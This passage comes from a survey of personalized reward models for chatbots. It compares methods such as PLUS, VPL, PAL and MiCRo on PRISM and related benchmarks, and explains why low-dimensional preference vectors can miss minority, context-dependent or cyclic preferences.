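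The method does seem better calibrated than the shared model. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from how often people actually made those choices by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model.

### Text profiles written by a trained model

In PLUS, the text-profile method from Nam and colleagues, a language model summarizes a person's tastes from three of their past choices. A reward model then uses the summary to predict which answer the person chose in another pair. The summarizer gets a larger reward when the reward model gives the chosen answer a higher probability, so it learns to include details that help prediction. Training alternates between the two models. For one PRISM participant, the summarizer wrote that the user "prefers detailed explanations and multiple credible sources" on certain topics.

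Nam and colleagues trained their models on data from 1,000 PRISM participants. They tested the models on new conversations with these participants and on 308 people who were not in the training data.

| Held-out accuracy on PRISM | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Shared model with a range of scores | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL's vector | 60.4% | 59.1% |
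| Past choices in the prompt | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summary from an untrained model | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Summary from PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |

For known users, PLUS was 2.5 points more accurate than VPL and 3.1 points more accurate than the shared model. The test had only about 1,000 pairs, so chance alone could move each figure by up to three points. For new users, both shared models beat PLUS and VPL, and the one with a range of scores, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, was the most accurate. Nam and colleagues conclude that predicting what the majority would choose is hard to improve on with so few people and such varied tastes.

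GPT-4o was also asked to predict which answer a participant would prefer. Giving it the summaries raised its accuracy from 52% to 73% on controversial topics and from 66% to 72% on new users. The newer GPT-4.1 gained about three points on controversial topics but nothing on new users, where it predicted 74% of choices with or without a summary. That was well above every trained reward model in the table. For new users, switching to a better general judge therefore improved accuracy more than adding any of the personal information.

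In a more widely quoted result, GPT-4o's answers won 72% of comparisons with its default ones when it had a PLUS summary. A reward model, rather than people, judged these answers. It was given what participants had said they wanted from a chatbot, and in the tests on PRISM, it predicted only about 62% of people's real choices.

### Personas and past examples

SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, writes a profile of a person without training a model for the purpose. A language model generates a possible reason for each of the person's choices, and the program keeps the reasons that led to correct predictions. The model then uses these reasons to write a persona, a short description of the person. Finally, the program adds a few of the person's most informative past choices to the prompt.

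To test SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only pairs of answers that five language models disagreed about, which makes the test hard for any general judge. Without personal information, Llama models scored between 52% and 54% on the PRISM pairs. SynthesizeMe raised these scores by up to 3.4 percentage points. Giving the largest model a person's demographic details instead did not help.

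VPL's vector was more accurate than these prompts, scoring 58% on the same pairs. But a shared reward model trained on PRISM reached 64% with the same base model. The shared model had an advantage because it could learn from all the training data, while the personal methods used only the filtered part. Adding personas to it raised or lowered its accuracy by about one point or less, which is within the margin of error.

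The personas may be too general to help much. PRISM's participants wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona matched its user's statement. The largest model's personas matched 56% of the time, but they also matched a random participant's statement about 46% of the time.

Shenfeld and colleagues directly compared PReF's vectors with instructions that PRISM's participants had written for a chatbot, using GPT-4o to simulate the participants' judgments. GPT-4o preferred answers that followed the written instructions to impersonal answers 62% of the time. It preferred answers guided by PReF's vectors to impersonal answers 77% of the time after five choices. GPT-4o had also made the choices from which PReF learned, which may have favored the vectors.

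Across these studies, neither vectors nor text has a consistent lead. On PRISM, both have usually had trouble beating a well-trained shared model.

### A benchmark built from personal requirements

The answers in each PRISM pair differ in quality as well as in how well they suit a particular person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PersonalRewardBench, tries to isolate personal fit. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of points that an answer for that user should cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them.

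Five human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for meeting the user's requirements, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5. The rejected answers scored slightly below the preferred ones on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, averaging between 4.3 and 4.7.

Ma and colleagues emphasize that the best model was only 75.9% accurate, and they present this as a failure of personalization. That model, again Gemini 3 Flash, received no information about the user, so its score measures how often a general judge picks the right answer, not how well the model personalizes. They attribute this accuracy to an overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. The small differences in quality may also have helped.

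The trained personal methods give a more relevant comparison:

| Accuracy | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

VPL beat the shared model by ten points on lifestyle questions and six on society questions, its best results on anything close to real users' needs. PAL did no better than guessing. These results do not show that a vector can predict people's choices, because the users never compared the answers. The methods also normally learn from several of a person's earlier choices, but the benchmark has only one question from each user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them.

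### Survey answers and chatbot choices

Survey answers seem much easier to personalize. On the World Values Survey, PAL, LoRe and *VISTA*'s value model all did clearly better with a person's own vector than with a stranger's. PAL and LoRe add little or nothing on PRISM, so the difference probably comes more from the data than from the methods.

The amount of data cannot fully explain this difference. *VISTA* got most of its gain from only a few answers, while 50 choices per person brought no gain on Community Alignment. A more likely reason is that survey questions are directly about opinions that tend to go together. Someone who says religion is important in their life will probably give predictable answers about prayer and belief in God. These patterns are also easier to learn because everyone answers the same questions.

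A choice between two chatbot answers is a less direct sign of what a person values. They may prefer one because it is correct, better organized or longer, even if the other fits their values better. No study here measured both kinds of prediction on the same people with the same model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A person's survey answers do not necessarily help predict their choices in a chat. PRISM's participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Nam and colleagues gave these ratings to a reward model. For known users, it predicted 62.6% of choices, compared with 59.8% for the shared model. For new users, it predicted 62.3%, slightly less than the shared model's 62.9%.

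The ratings may not distinguish people well. All three of Nam and colleagues' example participants rated factuality at 100, and two of them gave 100 to at least five of the eight qualities. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be factual and helpful, and high scores for both don't show which one a person would give up when an answer can't be both.

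## What happens to minority preferences

Held-out accuracy is usually an average over all users, so it can stay high while a method fails everyone with unusual tastes. A model that is always right about 950 people and guesses for another 50 is 97.5% accurate. Preference vectors are meant to avoid a shared reward model's bias towards the majority, but a vector with few entries can lose minority preferences too. It may be unable to represent some people's rankings of the answers, or the shared scoring functions may measure only what matters to most users. Someone who likes two very different things may also get a vector that reflects only one of them.

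Much of the evidence comes from recommender systems, where the idea behind factored rewards originated. These systems choose from a fixed catalog, whereas chatbots write new text.

### Rankings that no weights can produce

*The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) describes a hypothetical art judge who scores each painting on several attributes and ranks the paintings by a weighted average of those scores. In a factored reward, the basis functions correspond to the attributes, and the preference vector corresponds to the judge's weights.

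With one attribute, the judge can only rank the paintings from highest to lowest or the reverse. With two, the ranking depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which can turn through a full circle. Each pair of paintings swaps places twice during the turn. Ten paintings form 45 pairs, which makes 90 swaps and therefore 90 rankings. For n paintings and d attributes, Cover proved that the number of possible rankings Q follows the rule

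$$Q(n+1, d) = Q(n, d) + n\,Q(n, d-1)$$

starting from Q = 2 when there is one attribute or two paintings. The count is the same for almost any set of scores, and special alignments between them can only lower it. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings in all.

| Weights per person | Reachable rankings of ten items | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
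| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

These counts allow negative weights. If two weights must be non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe, each pair can swap places only once, so at most 46 rankings are possible.

Some of the missing rankings are ordinary. Suppose three answers score (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) on brevity and warmth, and a fourth scores (1, 1). The fourth lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so its weighted score is an average of theirs. As Cover pointed out, no weights can rank it first or last. Someone who likes moderately brief, slightly warm answers best therefore cannot get their favorite.

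An ideal point, as in PAL, can represent this person. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the number of possible rankings by distance from such a point. Ten items have at most 916 of these rankings in two dimensions and 10,366 in three, which are still tiny shares of all rankings. The shares shrink as items are added because the number of rankings by distance grows roughly as n^(2d) for n items in d dimensions, according to *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), far more slowly than the number of all rankings. With 100 items in two dimensions, there are about 12 million rankings by distance, while the number of all rankings has 158 digits.

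The same limit makes it possible to learn a person's taste from a few answers. Each comparison has two outcomes, so picking out one ranking from 3,628,800 takes at least 22 comparisons, while picking out one from 90 can take as few as seven. The counts don't show how many people lose out, because real rankings are far from random. Training favors functions that fit the most common preferences, so it is more likely to miss people with unusual ones.

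### Popular items and short vectors

Recommender systems usually show only a short list. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, proved that vectors with d entries can produce at most n^min(K, 2d) different ordered lists of the top K items out of n. If K is 1, the limit is n, so this bound doesn't restrict which item can come first.

That is somewhat reassuring for chatbots, which normally show one answer. But the same vector has to work for every prompt. Six weights can reproduce at most about 3% of the possible patterns of choices on 20 pairs of answers (33,328 of 1,048,576), according to a related formula that Cover cites.

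Ohsaka and Togashi also proved that popular items raise the rank of items similar to them. If a user's vector ranks every item in a popular set above every item in a rare set, it must also rank any item whose vector is an average of the popular items' vectors above the rare ones. The same holds for items in a wider region around those averages, and this region grows as either set grows. If nearly everyone prefers hits to obscure films, few of the vectors that fit people's choices can put an obscure film near the top.

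Their experiments used film ratings from MovieLens, listening data from the Million Song Dataset and product reviews from Epinions. On all three, models with short vectors recommended items that were much more popular than those recommended by models with longer vectors. On MovieLens and Epinions, shorter vectors also limited how much of the catalog the system could recommend. Some models with almost equal accuracy differed greatly in this respect, so a developer who compared only accuracy could choose the narrower one without noticing.

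The bias can also reinforce itself. Ohsaka and Togashi hid half of each user's history, trained a model on the rest and had it recommend 50 items. They added any hidden items it recommended to the training data, retrained it and repeated the process. On MovieLens, models with 128 or 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round but overtook it later because they had collected more varied data. A single accuracy test at the start would have favored the 64-dimension model, even though it did worse in the long run.

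The theorems apply to any model that multiplies a user's weights by an item's scores, which includes LoRe, PReF and reward features. They do not apply directly to VPL, whose network can combine the vector and the text in more complicated ways. However, posterior collapse can leave VPL with no personal information. The experimental results transfer less well to reward models. The recommender learned each film's vector from its ratings, so it had little information about rare films, while a reward model scores an answer from its text and can therefore score a style that few people choose. On the other hand, the recommenders mostly used 64 to 4,096 dimensions, while the factored rewards described earlier often use between 2 and 50 weights. A chatbot developer who collects choices only between answers from the current policy could create a similar feedback loop, but Ohsaka and Togashi did not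 test chatbots.

### Shared functions follow the majority

Suppose that 950 people care only about brevity, half with a taste of +1 and half with a taste of −1. Another 50 care only about warmth, with the same split. Each person's taste is equally strong, so the squared differences add up to 950 for brevity and 50 for warmth.

A method that minimizes total squared error and can keep only one dimension will keep brevity. Brevity explains 95% of the variation in the population but none of the variation among the 50 people. They all get a value of 0, so the model cannot distinguish those who love warm answers from those who hate them.

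Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarize data with a few dimensions, keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. PReF's decomposition is closely related to PCA, and Shenfeld and colleagues left out its weaker patterns. A pattern can be weak because it is noise or because only a few people share a strong taste, and its weakness alone does not show which. In methods that skip the decomposition, minimizing average prediction error similarly favors using the few available functions for common tastes.

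A group can lose out even if it is not a minority. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) shows that PCA can represent one group worse than another of equal size. For example, if 500 people have tastes of ±3 on brevity and 500 others have tastes of ±1 on warmth, brevity accounts for 90% of the variation, so PCA captures it first. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) summarizes experiments in which PCA's average error differed greatly between people with more and less education, even when the groups were similar in size.

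One remedy is to give some groups more weight. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) balances the total error against the worst-served group's extra error relative to the best representation for that group alone. Under certain conditions, this gives the same result as ordinary PCA with adjusted group weights.

In the example, counting each of the 50 people 19 times gives the two groups equal weight. The fairest single dimension then lies halfway between brevity and warmth. It keeps half of each group's variation, so the share of variation kept for the whole population falls from 95% to 50%. It also represents someone who loves brevity and doesn't care about warmth as (0.5, 0.5), a moderate liking for both.

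Adding a second dimension represents all 1,000 people exactly, so it works much better here than reweighting. Reweighting is more useful when developers have to limit the number of dimensions, because it affects which tastes those dimensions represent.

Reweighting groups also requires knowing who belongs to them, and people who share a rare taste in chatbot answers may have nothing else in common. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) avoids this problem by reweighting items instead of people. It found that PCA's main dimensions contain little information about less popular items and tend to describe single popular items rather than similarities between items. Its weighted version of PCA reduced both problems and improved recommendations. Chatbot developers could similarly try giving more weight to kinds of prompts or answers that are rare in their data.

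### One vector for two distant tastes

A different problem affects people with unusual combinations of interests. In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) studied systems that represent each user with one vector and recommend the items with the highest weighted scores.

If four films have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), a user with the vector (a, b) gives them scores of a, b, −a and −b. Any of the four can come first for some user, but the first and third can never be the clear top two. If one scores above zero, the other scores below zero, and at least one of the remaining films always scores zero or more. Training gives two films opposite vectors like these when most people who like one dislike the other. For someone who loves both, liking the first film pushes a up and liking the third pushes it down.

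Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 500 items on five topics, one of which was very unlike the others. A minority of users (20%) liked this topic and one of the four mainstream topics equally. Everyone else liked two mainstream topics. They trained a standard recommender on a sample of the ratings and looked at its top two recommendations for each user.

More than 99% of the items the system recommended to minority users came from the minority topic, although the share should have been about 45% based on their true preferences. The system never recommended one item from each topic to a minority user, although 30% of the pairs should have been mixed. It had therefore captured what was unusual about these users but not the taste they shared with others. For each pair of items, the researchers also constructed an imaginary user who liked only those two. When one item came from the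 minority topic and the other from a mainstream topic, the system could recommend the two together in only about 35% of cases.

Of the 400 most popular films on MovieLens, the system could recommend 89% individually, but only 8.1% of the 79,800 possible pairs were the top two for any of the almost 70,000 users. The most similar pairs appeared nearly 100 times as often as the least similar ones. Nobody knows these users' true preferences, and many people want two similar films, so it is unclear how much of this pattern is a failure.

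Longer vectors did not solve the problem in practice. In a simulation with randomly drawn tastes, lengthening the vectors to as many as 128 dimensions reduced prediction errors but did not make the recommended pairs more varied. With 64 dimensions, suitable vectors existed for most pairs, but ordinary training did not find them.

Guo and colleagues propose giving each person several vectors and scoring each item by whichever vector likes it best:

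$$s(j) = \max_i\; u_i \cdot v_j$$

Here v_j is the item's vector, and u_i is one of the user's vectors. A user with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives the four films scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the two opposite films score highest. The researchers proved that this always works if a person has at least as many vectors as the list has places, and if every item can come first for some vector. Their experiments compared the ordinary recommender with users' true preferences, which they had generated with the same maximum rule. They did not compare it with a trained system that used several vectors, so the remedy still needs a practical test.

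A chatbot does not have to fit a person's two interests into one list, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in conversation. A single vector can still fail for someone who likes either one-line answers or very thorough ones but dislikes anything in between. If the answers score 2, −2 and 0 on brevity, no single weight can put both extremes above the middle. Two vectors with weights of 1 and −1 give both extremes a score of 2 and the middle 0, if each answer takes the higher of its two scores. An extra basis function for distance from medium length would also work. Using several vectors requires estimating more weights, and the calculation is no longer a simple logistic regression with one best solution.

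### Extra weight for people who are hard to predict

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, a method intended to directly help users whom language models serve poorly. It uses a factored reward with two basis functions. Everyone starts with the same weights, which the method adjusts for each person in one training step, using 10% of that person's training choices. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other 90% and uses the errors to improve both the basis functions and the shared starting weights. Training therefore favors starting weights that are easy to adapt over ones that already suit the average person.

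People with large errors have more influence on these improvements. If L_i is the error for person i after the adjustment, the method multiplies it by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L_i - \tau)/\gamma}}$$

The threshold τ separates the harder half of the users in each training batch from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. A user whose error is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose error is 0.5 below it gets 0.27, so the easier users always have some influence on training.

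The extra weight had a small effect. For the 10% of users with the lowest accuracy on PRISM, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 37.9% among people in the training data and from 37.2% to 37.9% among new people. These figures varied by about one percentage point between random splits of the data. Average accuracy also rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The common starting point mattered more, since accuracy for the lowest 10% was about 36% without it.

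| Held-out accuracy, average of known and new users | PRISM | Reddit summaries, 100 training pairs per person |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 68.8% |

The 38% accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users is worse than guessing, but chance could produce it even if the model does not systematically misjudge them. If a model were right 65% of the time for every person, and each person had ten test choices, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. PRISM has few choices per person, so the low accuracy for its worst-served users may be mostly luck. In the Reddit data, each person had well over a thousand test choices, and accuracy for the worst-served users did not fall below chance. But that data has only 40 people, half of them known and half new, so the worst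 tenth of either half is two people.

Some people may be hard to predict because they choose inconsistently, not because they have distinct minority tastes, and giving them more weight makes the model learn from noise. This may be why accuracy fell, both overall and for the worst-served users, when Cai and colleagues gave extra weight to only the hardest tenth of each batch. *VISTA*'s results on survey answers are clearer evidence that personal vectors can help with minority views, though its steered model still usually gave the majority's answer.

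### Who has to be in the training data

Extra weight cannot help a minority preference if nobody in the training data holds it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows how varied the training users must be for a system to learn a factored reward efficiently. It measures failure by regret, the reward a person loses when the system ranks the wrong answer first.

Kang requires that the users' weights together cover every direction of taste that could change which answer is best. If they do, a simple learner makes a limited number of mistakes that add to its regret, and its total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long it runs. If they do not, every learner in a broad class has cases where its total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

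The condition depends on how visible an error in the basis functions is. If g is the error in the functions' scores for an answer and λ is a user's weight vector, the average squared effect on users' rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g^{\top} G\, g\right], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda \lambda^{\top}\right]$$

With 950 people who care about brevity and 50 who care about warmth, an error of 1 in the brevity function contributes 0.95, while the same error in the warmth function contributes 0.05. The data therefore satisfy the condition, but the evidence about warmth is 19 times weaker. If the developers' sample includes none of the 50, an error in the warmth function contributes nothing, so training cannot detect it, and a newcomer who cares about warmth gets unreliable scores.

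A small sample of raters can easily miss a minority preference. If 5% of a population has a certain taste, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen raters share it. With 100 raters, the chance falls to 0.6%, but it is still 37% for a taste that 1% of people have.

Kang assumes that people's rewards are weighted sums, that the model has enough dimensions to represent them, and that each person's best answer is clearly better than their second best. The theorem is about having the right people in the data, so it doesn't cover cases where the vector has too few dimensions. In Kang's main simulation, ten users had tastes in ten dimensions. Most mistakes came early and total regret leveled off, as the theorem predicts. But the simulation ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user, far more than any real person would provide.

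### A few groups instead of individual vectors

Another approach sorts people with similar tastes into a small number of groups instead of giving each person a unique vector. A person's preference vector then has a 1 for their group and a 0 for each of the others. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for devices such as powered exoskeletons. US regulators require safety and clinical evidence for medical exoskeletons, and testing a separate policy for every user would be impractical.

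The PREC method first trains an encoder on recorded movements without using anyone's preferences. It then gives each group its own reward model and repeats two steps. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their judgments, then retrains each reward model, mainly on the judgments of its group's members. Finally, it trains one policy per group. Because each group pools its members' judgments, PREC can learn a rare taste from several people who each provide only a little evidence.

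Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. Each of 30 scripted users weighted three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labeled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. With five groups and 50 labels per user, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how well the groups separated users' true tastes (the maximum is 1), while the next best method scored 0.27. With two groups, the methods were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

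The researchers measured how much each user would like their group's policy, then averaged the results across all users and across the worst-off 30%. With three or five groups and accurate labels, PREC did better on both averages, for all four robots, than a single policy for everyone, a separate model for each user and a version of VPL adapted to the task. This largely held after the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

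The worst-off users still did much worse than average. On the four-legged Ant robot, their satisfaction was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the versions with two, three and five groups, compared with 0.47 for all users. The experiments involved no real people or language models. A chatbot developer has less need to limit the number of policies, because one policy can take many vectors as input. However, a handful of reward models would be easier to inspect than thousands of personal ones.

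Grouping protects a minority only if there are enough groups. The 1,000 people in the earlier example have four tastes, shared by 475, 475, 25 and 25 people. With two groups, the best split separates those who like brevity from those who dislike it, so the 50 people who care about warmth have to join one or the other.

A minority with its own group could still lose influence over that group's reward model. To keep small groups stable, PREC also trains each group's model on everyone outside the group, at 5% of the normal weight. If all 50 people who care about warmth formed one group, the 950 outsiders would count as much as 47.5 members and supply nearly half of the training signal. The 5% setting was chosen for 30 users, so a developer with a much larger population would have to lower it.

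## Preferences that change with the situation

A fixed preference vector can fail someone with ordinary, consistent tastes if what that person wants depends on the situation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants one kind of response when casually exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision. A fixed set of weights can still produce different preferences in different situations if the features depend on the situation, so the paper's conclusion that no static preference model can capture such variation is too strong.

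### When two wishes cancel

Suppose Maria wants short answers about code and long answers about health. Suppose also that a factored reward has a single basis function, which gives a long answer 1 point and a short answer 0. Maria compares ten pairs of answers about code and always picks the short one, then ten pairs about health and always picks the long one. A positive weight on length makes her health choices more probable and her coding choices less probable, and a negative weight does the reverse. The best fit is a weight of 0, which gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being picked. Her vector is the same as that of someone who doesn't care about length.

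If sixteen of the twenty pairs are about code, the best weight is ln(4/16) = −1.39. The model now predicts that Maria always picks the short answer. It is right 80% of the time overall and wrong about every health question.

A second basis function solves the problem if it equals the length score for coding questions and 0 for all others. With a weight of 2 on length and −4 on length in coding questions, a long answer about health scores 2 points more than a short one. A long answer about code scores 2 points less, because 2 − 4 = −2. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that Maria picks the long answer 88% of the time for health and 12% of the time for code. Developers could also keep the single function and let its weight depend on the prompt, at 2 for health and −2 for code. In general, context has to enter through the features or through the vector:

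$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_u(x, y) = w_u(x) \cdot \phi(y)$$

If neither φ nor w depends on the prompt x, the model can't recover both of Maria's wishes, however much data it is trained on. Even if one of them does depend on x, the model can't distinguish between two situations that produce the same prompt. For example, someone might ask about a drug's side effects out of curiosity one day, then ask the same question the next day before taking it.

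The basis functions in LoRe and PReF take the prompt as input, so training could produce a feature such as "length in coding questions" if enough users needed it. But six features that each vary across five topics require 30 weights, and the person has to answer questions about every topic.

Some reactions to context need no personal vector because most people share them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. A response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received about 5.6 more points out of 100. This bonus grew by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and by 1.7 points in conversations about controversial topics. A shared reward model can learn such shifts, so the vector only has to capture how a person's reactions differ from everyone else's.

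People also differ in how context changes their preferences, at least with robots. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) asked 12 people how a robot's distance from a stove should matter in different contexts. Seven described the same general preference, and five had their own variations. For instance, when the stove was off, one person treated all positions alike, while another still wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above it.

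### Identifying the context first

An early proposal for language models divides the task into two steps. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first identify the context and then predict the preference within it. They proved a limit on the resulting error. If Δ is the true gap in value between two answers, hats mark the model's estimates, c is the true context and ĉ is the model's guess, then

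$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term is the error the model would make if given the correct context, and the second is the extra error from inferring the wrong one. If a model represents Maria's tastes exactly but classifies a coding question as a health question, it predicts a gap of 2 instead of −2, an error of 4.

To test the second step, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write RPR, a dataset in which each prompt has two answers and two contexts that favor opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the version about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales. Without the context, every model scored about 50%. A reward model they trained on such pairs scored 98.5% when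 the context was a short criterion and 96.2% when it described a scenario.

A general description of the user helped less. GPT-4 Turbo relabeled the test pairs as five invented users would, and the reward model correctly predicted 80% of these labels with the users' profiles and 53% without them. When the profiles were instead inferred from 32 of each user's choices, it predicted 76%. These figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones because the profile-based labels were harder to predict. Even GPT-4 Turbo matched its own labels only 74% of the time when it scored the answers one at a time.

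Models can also ignore the context they are given. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to reward bad answers, which should have reversed the usual preferences. On one benchmark, the evaluation model Prometheus-2 still favored the better answer 71% of the time.

### Vectors and mixtures that depend on the prompt

One version of PAL makes the vector itself depend on the prompt. Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with a function g_k that takes a prompt and returns a direction in the space of answers. A person's fixed mixing proportions then combine these directions:

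$$z_u(x) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, g_k(x), \qquad r_u(x, y) = f(y) \cdot z_u(x)$$

Here f(y) is the answer's position in that space. Suppose the space has one dimension, where +1 means long and −1 means short. The first prototype returns −1 for code and +1 for health, and the second returns the opposite. Maria's proportions are (1, 0). But these prototypes can't represent someone who wants short answers about everything. Proportions of (a, 1 − a) give 1 − 2a for code and 2a − 1 for health, so the two values always have opposite signs or are both zero. PAL would need another prototype for that person.

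PAL's high accuracy on Reddit summaries says little about this ability, because no simulated user's taste in that test changed with the prompt.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use the prompt to choose between several reward models. A small network called a router reads the prompt and gives each reward model a weight f_k(x), and the system averages their predictions:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B))}}$$

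MiCRo first learns the reward models and the router from ordinary pooled comparisons. It then adjusts the router using 50 examples per attribute, such as clarity or humor, in which the context states what the user wants. For each example, it multiplies each reward model's weight by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability that model assigned to the actual choice and τ controls the size of the adjustment. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two reward models start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 to the actual choice, their new weights at τ = 1 are also 0.88 and 0.12. The router learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context, so that it can weight the reward models for new prompts and contexts.

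| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| A general set of about 700,000 pairs | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The 16-point gain on RPR is misleading on its own. The single model did badly there because it had trained on conflicting criteria, and after training on the large general dataset it came within about a point of MiCRo. Only MiCRo learned from labeled contexts, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge were partly synthetic. MiCRo has no vector for each person. Two people who enter the same prompt and context get the same mixture, so personal differences affect the mixture only if they appear in the context.

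### Preferences that form a cycle

The situation can even change from one comparison to the next. Suppose someone prefers answer A to B because it is more honest, B to C because it is more helpful, and C to A because it is more honest. To match these preferences, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Adding a preference vector doesn't help, because the reward model still gives each answer a single score for that person. Any ranking of the three answers gets at most two of the three comparisons right.

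The general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each answer a vector and computes a score for the pair. If the vectors have two entries, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the score is

$$s(A, B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

The Bradley–Terry formula converts this score into a probability. For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from A to B, so each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three answers spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with a score of sin 120° = 0.87, or a probability of 70%. The model can multiply the score by a factor that depends on the prompt, and a factor of 4 raises the probability to 97%. If the second entry is 1 for every answer, the score becomes a₁ − b₁, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

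On four datasets of cyclic preferences, the general preference model predicted every comparison correctly, while ordinary reward models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. Zhang and colleagues built these cycles by switching between ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, as in the example above. Each dataset had only 216 to 363 instances. The results show that the model can represent cycles, but not that real people's preferences contain many of them.

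Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that with two entries per answer, the model can't represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats them all. The fourth answer beats only those within half a turn ahead of it, and a cycle has to go all the way around. More entries help, but for any fixed number, there are still some cycles that the model can't represent together with an answer that beats every answer in them. Huang and colleagues therefore combine the cyclic part with an ordinary score for each answer. With a small base model, this improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.2 points.

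Knowing the criterion would also remove the cycle. In the example, the order is C, A, B when judged on honesty, and B comes before C when judged on helpfulness. If the data recorded the criterion used for each choice, an ordinary reward model that takes the criterion as input could represent them all.

### The dispute over stable values

*VISTA* represents people's values instead of their tastes in answers. It relies on work by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1992), who held that people share much the same structure of values but differ in the priority they give each one. According to *VISTA*, these priorities hold across situations.

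Other researchers doubt that general values predict behavior well. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) argue in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* that a value's effect on behavior depends heavily on context, because a person goes through several phases of decision-making before acting on it. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* adds that people keep reinterpreting their values as circumstances change, which a questionnaire that returns a fixed set of scores can't show.

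A person's moral values could stay the same while their preferences between actions change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes moral values, such as putting equality before efficiency, from preferences between the available actions, and reports that for many participants these preferences change from session to session.

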